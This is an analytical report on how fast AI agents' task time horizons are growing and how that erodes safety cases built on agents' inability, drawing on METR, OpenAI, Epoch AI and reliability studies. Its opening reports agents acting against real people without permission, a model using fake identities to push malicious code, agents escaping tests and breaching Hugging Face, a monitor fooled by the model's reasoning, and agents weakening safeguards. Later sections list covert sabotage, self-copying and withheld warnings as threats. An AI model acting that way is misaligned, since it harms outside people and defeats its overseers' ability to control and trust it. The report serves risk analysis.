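None of these events was a catastrophe, and the agents' failures are only part of the reason. Failure limited the harm most clearly in tests at AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in these tests that acted against real people and organisations without permission. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 such instances in 122 attempts over four days in July. All were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no harm. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake identities to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

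Other people's defences and some luck did much to limit the harm in the Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic. The software repository removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that were testing new packages in isolation.

OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists Meta, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies whose models left their test environments and attacked outside platforms.

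A sceptic can fairly reply that these were careless tests of systems built to attack things. Before the METR investigators reported, the writer Cal Newport argued that the companies already knew such systems might break out of their tests if tested carelessly. Most of the tests also ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious.

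That is good evidence that such break-ins are rare in normal use. It doesn't show that weak autonomy prevents something worse, because none of these agents was trying to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards that might have stopped them are part of a control argument, which depends on somebody noticing in time. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI wasn't monitoring those tests. The two companies that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed that Claude had broken in, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

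A monitor can also repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

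## How fast has the margin been closing?

The incidents of 2026 did not require months of dependable work. Harms that do require it are out of reach only while agents' time horizons are short, and those horizons have been lengthening quickly. METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for leading models are:

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not measured |
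| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | just under 1 hour | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's page in May 2026 | not measured | at least 16 hours |

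The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research. On Time Horizon 1.1, the best horizon grew twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, in just under a year, doubling about every three months. Only the last two rows include METR's March correction, which shortened recent horizons, so the growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

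### How long a doubling takes

Estimates of the doubling time depend on which models and which tasks METR includes:

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original suite | 109 days | 10 times |
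| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Time Horizon 1.1 and its successor, TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

METR usually rounds the first figure to seven months and describes the trend since 2023 as a doubling about every four months.

The measured doubling time depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed task suites in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Over the roughly two years between the two models, the old estimates imply 5.1 doublings, or one every 4.8 months, and the new ones imply 6.5, or one every 3.8 months. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

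The evidence for a speed-up is still fairly good. On the original suite, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, so the data were consistent with no change from the long-run doubling time of 196 days. On Time Horizon 1.1, the interval was 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196. Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the difference, since ErnestScribbler found that they barely affect the doubling time.

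Part of the early speed-up may come from measuring horizons in human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. The best models passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the doublings in that period may have required little improvement in ability. This can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already past 30 minutes.

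### The November 2026 suite

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from TH2, the successor to the nearly saturated Time Horizon 1.1. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement.

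*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which would take about six months at 3.6 months per doubling.

TH2 seems to have extended the range of measurement without changing the trend much. Its doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months) lies between the two estimates METR had made from Time Horizon 1.1 alone. Changing the task suite can create or hide growth, as January's change did, so the difference between 3.6 months and four months is too small to mean much.

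### What forecasters expected

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

By 5 March, Cotra thought that estimate was much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's data included 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes slightly more than three doublings, so her guess implies a doubling about every 3.5 months.

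GPT-6 Astra's work-week time horizon already matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast. It is well below 100 hours, but the March guess could still prove right because OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Cotra's January error came mostly from the growth rate she assumed. A 3.6-month doubling time, starting from five hours in late November 2025, would have given roughly 60 hours by the end of 2026. Her mistake was reasonable, because avoiding it would have meant trusting two years of data over seven years of data.

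Experts have also expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having earlier seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and noted that much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps.

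### From 12 hours to a working month

A developer whose safety case rests on weak autonomy needs to know how long the margin will last. If the best horizon is $H$, a harmful project needs a horizon of $H^{*}$, and the doubling time is $D$, the time left is

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^{*}}{H}\right)$$

For a project of one working month, or 167 hours, an agent with a 12-hour horizon needs $\log_2(167/12) = 3.8$ doublings. The table gives the time left in months from each model's release:

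| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% success | 3.8 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours at 50% success | 2.1 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Opus 4.6, 1 h 10 min at 80% success | 7.2 | 50 | 29 | 26 |

If counted from February 2026, the 27 months would end in spring 2028 and the 14 months in spring 2027. Both dates fall early in the 2027 to 2031 range that *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives for AI handling month-long expert tasks.

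A harm that requires an AI to succeed 80% of the time is much further away than one that requires it to succeed only 50% of the time. The last row assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which may not be true.

The time left grows slowly with the length of the project. A project of a full working year is 12 times as long as a one-month project but needs only 3.6 more doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Uncertainty about the current horizon makes a large difference because the time left is already short. At the same rate, the low end of Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours) leaves 18 months for a one-month project, and the high end (66 hours) leaves five.

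These rates are averages, but the horizon rises in jumps as new models arrive. A 3.6-month doubling time implies growth of about 60% over the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the measured horizon more than doubled. A developer choosing the allowance for gains before the next test ($g$ in the inability argument) should therefore consider the largest recent jump as well as the trend.

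An agent might not need a one-month horizon to complete a one-month project. Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month of software work and almost has to divide a year of it. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon is only one doubling below 80 hours, but that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and doing tasks consistently would require a much higher one.

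Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole that written records don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might take two months. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly wide range of software projects, because agents are cheaper and far more patient than people and could keep much fuller records.

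### The lead of unreleased models

METR's public page lags behind the models AI companies have. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, measuring it takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. The May version of the page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The lead of unreleased models over public ones varies, and outsiders rarely know its size. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, and Anthropic announced the model in November, so the lead was at least five weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon grows by about a quarter in five weeks. With a three-month lead, an unreleased model's horizon would be about 1.8 times as long as that of the best public model.

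Covert sabotage and automated research can both happen inside the company before a model is released, so the internal model is the relevant one for these risks. Estimates of the remaining time based on public measurements are therefore too long by the internal model's lead over released ones. If GPT-6 Astra's seven months are right, a three-month lead leaves four.

Including unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

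### Why growth sped up

The best-supported explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. This works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without external tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. That fits the explanation, but WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

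METR's suites mostly test the kind of work that this training improves. Horizons for covert sabotage could therefore grow more slowly than the measured rate, while horizons for break-ins are more likely to match that rate.

Computing power explains the older growth in time horizons better than the recent growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on LessWrong, cites research by Whitfill and colleagues showing that training compute and time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, but computing costs have not grown correspondingly faster. The essay infers that capabilities depend less on compute than people had thought, because companies can find new methods that use it better. It also considers Ord's suggestion that most of the recent gains came from spending more on running the models.

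A newer explanation is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's AECI, which is based on benchmark scores, so the finding can't be converted directly into a doubling time for horizons.

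The cause is much less certain than the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right, the margin against automated research may be narrower than time horizons suggest. *METR Time Horizons* included a guess that AI would roughly double the speed of a company's internal research once horizons reached about six months. But METR made its estimate of doubled progress when the best public models had horizons of about a week.

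### Reasons to expect a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase reinforcement learning tenfold at little cost while it was a tiny share of their computing budgets, but they can't keep doing so once that share is sizeable. The same applies to spending on running models, if that was the main cause of the growth. In the longer term, money is also a limit, because continuing to expand computing at the recent pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

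The November update found no slowdown, which counts somewhat against the earlier of those dates. But a slowdown in the last few months would barely change a trend fitted to several years of models. METR also can't predict a slowdown by fitting a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

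Horizons measured at higher success rates give some evidence of slower growth. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that the 80% horizon hardly grew for a while after GPT-4, rose rapidly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to roughly its earlier slope after o3. Another observed that Opus 4.6 looked like a leap at 50% but lay close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. METR had described the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. If they have since diverged, the margin against projects that need dependable work is shrinking more slowly than the headline figure suggests, though noise in the estimates for recent models could produce the same pattern. Naam (2026) also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are growing much more slowly.

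A gradual change in the doubling time would make little difference over the next few doublings. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, it would take 14 months to get from Opus 4.6's horizon to a one-month horizon. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, it would take 16 months, and if each took 10% less time, it would take 12. Only an abrupt return to the seven-month doubling time would add much time, and even then it would take only 14 months to get from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon.

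## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Those dates assume that agents do about as well on real projects as on METR's tasks. Records of everyday work inside AI companies suggest they do considerably worse, which would make the safety margin wider than the benchmarks imply.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post about how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task with no human intervention:

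| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

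METR's formula can roughly convert these rates into time horizons. If every task has the middle length for its band, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the curve through the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, and the curve through the March rates gives 51 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week, 18 times the October figure. The horizon on OpenAI's own work would also have doubled more slowly, in about five months compared with 3.6 months on METR's suites. A harmful project of one working month would be 6.2 doublings away from the October horizon, compared with 2.1 from the horizon on METR's tasks.

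The calculation's accuracy depends on OpenAI's estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title, describes the method the company used before updating it for November. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Messy tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, so this probably makes the agents look more capable than they are.

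Counting only unaided successes, by contrast, understates what agents can do alone. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those agents would have failed without help, but researchers may also step in because they are impatient or have changed their minds. The unaided rate therefore can't provide the upper limit on ability required by an argument that relies on inability. Despite the frequent interventions, OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, because its definition of an intern allows for human direction.

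OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and that this alone could greatly change the success rate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones of the same length. If 26% of the tasks researchers delegate are routine, the agent succeeds 23% of the time. If they raise that share to 72%, its success rate doubles to 46%, even though the agent is no better.

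OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the mix of tasks probably became harder, at least in part. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement. But researchers also hold back work they don't expect an agent to manage. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether they could do a whole research job.

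### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam argued that benchmark horizons are badly misleading, using OpenAI's internal data and similar data from the model card that Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam started from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and converted it into the horizon a model would be expected to have on METR's tasks. Naam then compared the result with the 80% horizon on work inside each company, and did the same for the original *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress:

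| Horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred from the ECI for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 12 minutes looks plausible, since the curve through OpenAI's October rates has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But the 16-minute estimate is extrapolated from much longer tasks, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

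Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The same rough calculation supports this, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubles.

### How much of the gap is real?

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections: the ECI may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the tasks may have been impossible.

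The ECI objection has some merit, because the index mixes skills that don't always improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but loses on software engineering, 164 to 167. A horizon inferred from Astra's overall score is therefore raised by its skill at mathematics.

Naam's 26.7-hour figure also looks too long next to METR's measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the best horizon would have had to double every month and a half. At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, it would have reached a little over four hours. That is about a sixth of Naam's figure, which narrows the gap, but it is still more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

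Anthropic's possible lead explains even less. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's rate, and nobody has produced evidence of a lead that long. A smaller lead is plausible, but outsiders can't easily measure it. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its own pace of progress. The missing evidence matters for safety because the remaining margin depends on the strongest agents, wherever they are.

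Impossible tasks are a more serious problem at 80% success than at 50%. If a fifth of the tasks in some set were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%, and its 80% horizon would look very short however capable it was. The table shows how OpenAI's October horizons change if some share of the tasks in both bands was impossible:

| Share of tasks that nobody could do | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
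|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 3 h | 26 min |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 17 min |

The share of impossible tasks was at most 21% for monitoring training runs, since agents completed 79% of those tasks, but it could have been higher for other work. A research request can easily be impossible because it rests on a mistaken idea or needs data that don't exist, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. People would also fail some delegated tasks, and an 80% standard is hard for anyone to meet, since METR's own testers finished only about half of its 1.5-hour tasks.

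A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time may matter more than any of Naam's three objections. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take, and if that means a researcher who already knows the code, each of its hours represents more work than one of METR's. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems in its own code. At that ratio, 12 minutes of a maintainer's work would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours, and the top of that range is close to the four hours that METR's trend predicts. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could change horizons by a factor of about 2.3.

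Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to use a 26.7-hour horizon to predict what work an agent can do dependably inside a company, but it is much weaker evidence that benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities a hundredfold. A developer can avoid part of the problem by using consistent units. For example, if it estimates that an act of sabotage would take one of its own engineers a week, it can compare that estimate with horizons measured in its engineers' time.

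### Work that needs judgement

An agent with plenty of time can still produce something that nobody can use, and different units can't explain why. METR tested this directly in the November update to its time horizons. According to Newsroom America, citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement as well as tasks that a program can check. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

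The models are improving at this work too. METR describes recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Since METR's staff found none of the designs useful, a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade each answer, which is slow, and they may disagree. A developer can therefore see that poor judgement is holding its models back today without being able to forecast when that will end.

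METR now uses both kinds of task when it tests a model before release. In September, METR (2026) spent ten working days evaluating Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was to speed up the training of a small language model, with the result measured by time. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own routine work and found examples of poor judgement. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and had many examples to follow, but it put so much into the chart that the chart communicated nothing well.

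In October, the leading models' work met an average of 65% of the items on a grading list, but every piece would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it. An agent can have a respectable average and still finish few tasks. If a task had ten items and an agent passed or failed each independently, a 65% pass rate per item would mean passing all ten about 1% of the time. Even at 90% per item, the agent would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

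Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In METR's June tests, Claude Mythos 5 likewise did well on hard software tasks but made poor choices in open-ended research. Newer models haven't closed this gap. None of the six that Hong tested in November, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

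Epoch AI removed a simple charting task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step of their work with AI.

Agents also have low but fast-rising success rates on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges count a project as a success only if the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Better scaffolds accounted for some of the gain. The low success rate doesn't come from the messiness of real work alone, because many of the projects are visual and agents have long been much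 weaker at visual work than at code.

### Which harmful projects resemble which kind of work

The wider margin that these studies suggest applies only to harmful projects with the same difficulties. The main threats compare as follows:

| Harmful project | How soon the agent learns whether a step worked | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into poorly defended systems | Almost at once | Security tests |
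| Copying itself to another machine | Almost at once, by asking the copy a question | Palisade's replication tests |
| Making AI training faster | Minutes or hours | METR's training-speed task |
| Keeping copies running for months | Sometimes only when a defender removes one | No close equivalent |
| Designing new AI experiments | Only after paying to run them | Epoch AI's tests of its own work |
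| Choosing research directions | Months or years | METR's evaluation-design task |
| Hiding a flaw in safety research | Perhaps never | Judgement tasks, loosely |

For the first three, benchmark horizons are a reasonable guide, and a developer shouldn't claim extra margin because agents make ugly charts. For the last three, results from real work are more relevant. Full automation of AI research needs both kinds of ability, so poor judgement can hold it up even after agents do nearly all the engineering. In the meantime, people can supply the judgement and let agents do the rest, as OpenAI's researchers already do.

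OpenAI's rates for particular jobs need the same care. The 25% rate for serving code, for example, may not indicate protection against self-copying. A copy needs software to run it, but an agent copying itself can install a ready-made program, while OpenAI's researchers presumably ask for new code suited to the company's own systems.

The 79% for monitoring training runs is less reassuring than it looks for a different reason. People who come to rely on an agent for monitoring will check the runs less often themselves, which gives the agent an opportunity to withhold a warning, a form of sabotage that requires no long plan. Weakening a safeguard can also be quick. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said in a 20 October incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

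Real work and harmful work also have different standards of success. A client can reject a working web app because it looks amateurish, and Epoch AI can fail a chart for being cluttered, but malicious code only has to run. Rates such as 15.8% may therefore understate what an agent could do on harmful tasks that don't require polish. Covert sabotage does require it, because a reviewer who rejects clumsy work may find the flaw hidden in it.

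## Will the last failures disappear smoothly or persist?

Covert sabotage may have to work the first time, so it could need an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. Nobody has measured the length of tasks that agents can complete that reliably. METR expects time horizons at high success rates to follow the same trend as the ones it publishes, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If so, the last failures will disappear about as fast as the common ones did.

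The other view is that a long tail of very many kinds of failure will remain, each of them rare. Fixing one kind does little to fix the others, so the last few per cent could take far longer than the first 90. Naam sees such a "reliability gap" in the data from OpenAI and Google. Mittal found that larger models were more reliable at each step, but with diminishing returns, and that none was perfect on any non-trivial task. That last finding fits either view, since an error rate can keep halving without ever reaching zero, and the two views differ over how long each halving takes.

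### From 12 hours to 20 seconds

Both sides agree that horizons shrink when the required success rate rises. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and Epoch AI has argued that requiring higher reliability would shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. How much shorter a 99% horizon would be depends on how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

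Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If its hazard is constant, its 99% horizon is

$$12\text{ h} \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right) \approx 10\text{ minutes}$$

METR's logistic curve also needs the 80% horizon. If that is 1.2 hours, close to the estimate for Opus 4.6, the steepness $b$ is about 0.6 and the 99% horizon is

$$12\text{ h} \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 20\text{ seconds}$$

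| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 12 min |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | half a second |

The 80% horizon isn't enough to determine the 99% horizon either. A Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% points puts the 99% horizon at about 8 seconds.

At METR's recent rate, this agent would reach even odds on a project of one working month in about 14 months. The wait for a 99% chance is much longer:

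| 99% horizon now | Months needed if it doubles every 3.6 months | Months needed if it doubles half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 36 | 71 |
| 20 seconds | 53 | 107 |

The middle column shows METR's view, and the last shows one version of the long tail. If a developer relies on the need for near-perfect work as a safety margin, that margin could therefore last either three or nine years from February 2026.

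### Why the data can't settle it

If the logistic curve is equally steep for every model, all the horizons grow in proportion, as METR expects. Barry's March note for METR gives this some support. Of the curves Barry compared, a logistic curve with one steepness shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

We can learn little about the last 1% from that comparison, though. Barry also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, however short the task, because some research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 tries. This curve predicted the results about as well as the ordinary one. In the example, such a ceiling would cut the 99% horizon from about 20 seconds to 7, and the agent would have no 99.9% horizon.

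To measure the tail directly, we would need the roughly 300 varied tasks at every length that Kwa's note for METR calls for. An agent has to pass about that many without a failure before we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Almost none of the tasks can be faulty, because if 2% were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. A single faulty task would be 1.5% of the 66 shortest tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

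The slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks seems to favour a long tail of failures, but the growth would also be slow if a fixed share of the tasks were impossible.

METR's repeated runs suggest that many failures are specific to particular tasks and not just bad luck. Zhao cites further evidence from Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average, this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas in Zhao's model a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

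### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The broadest attempt to measure this is the study by Rabanser and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and since extended to models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and built twelve measures from them:

| Dimension | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
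| Consistency | Run each task five times | Low for all models; agents chose similar kinds of action but varied the order |
| Robustness | Make tools fail 20% of the time, change data formats, reword the instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | Confidence now matches average success better, but often doesn't show which tasks failed |
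| Severity of failure | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the commonest violation |

The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Their overall reliability score is an average of the first three dimensions. It excludes severity because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because open-ended web research offers more ways to fail.

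Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This partly reflects how the study defines consistency, so it is weaker evidence against a smooth decline in failures than it first appears. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks gets the maximum score of 1. If a later version still solves those every time and now succeeds half the time on the others, its accuracy rises from 50% to 75% but its consistency falls to 0.5. The later version is at least as good at every task, and more dangerous if the second half includes a harmful one. A flat reliability score is a good reason not to leave an agent unsupervised, but it doesn't show that the failure rate has stopped falling.

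Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept it only for a model close to perfect accuracy, and argue that agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later applied their framework to CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents underestimated their own success, reporting 32% confidence on average when 93% of runs succeeded.

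McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently than older ones on every benchmark except HealthBench, the medical benchmark. On security challenges, FrontierMath and terminal work, the gains were larger on the harder tasks.

### What the remaining failures look like

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of very high reliability, uses questions that most people find easy. It contains 136 families of four closely related prompts, on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times.

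| Model | Wrong on a single try | At least one wrong in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.3% | 50.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 7.6% |

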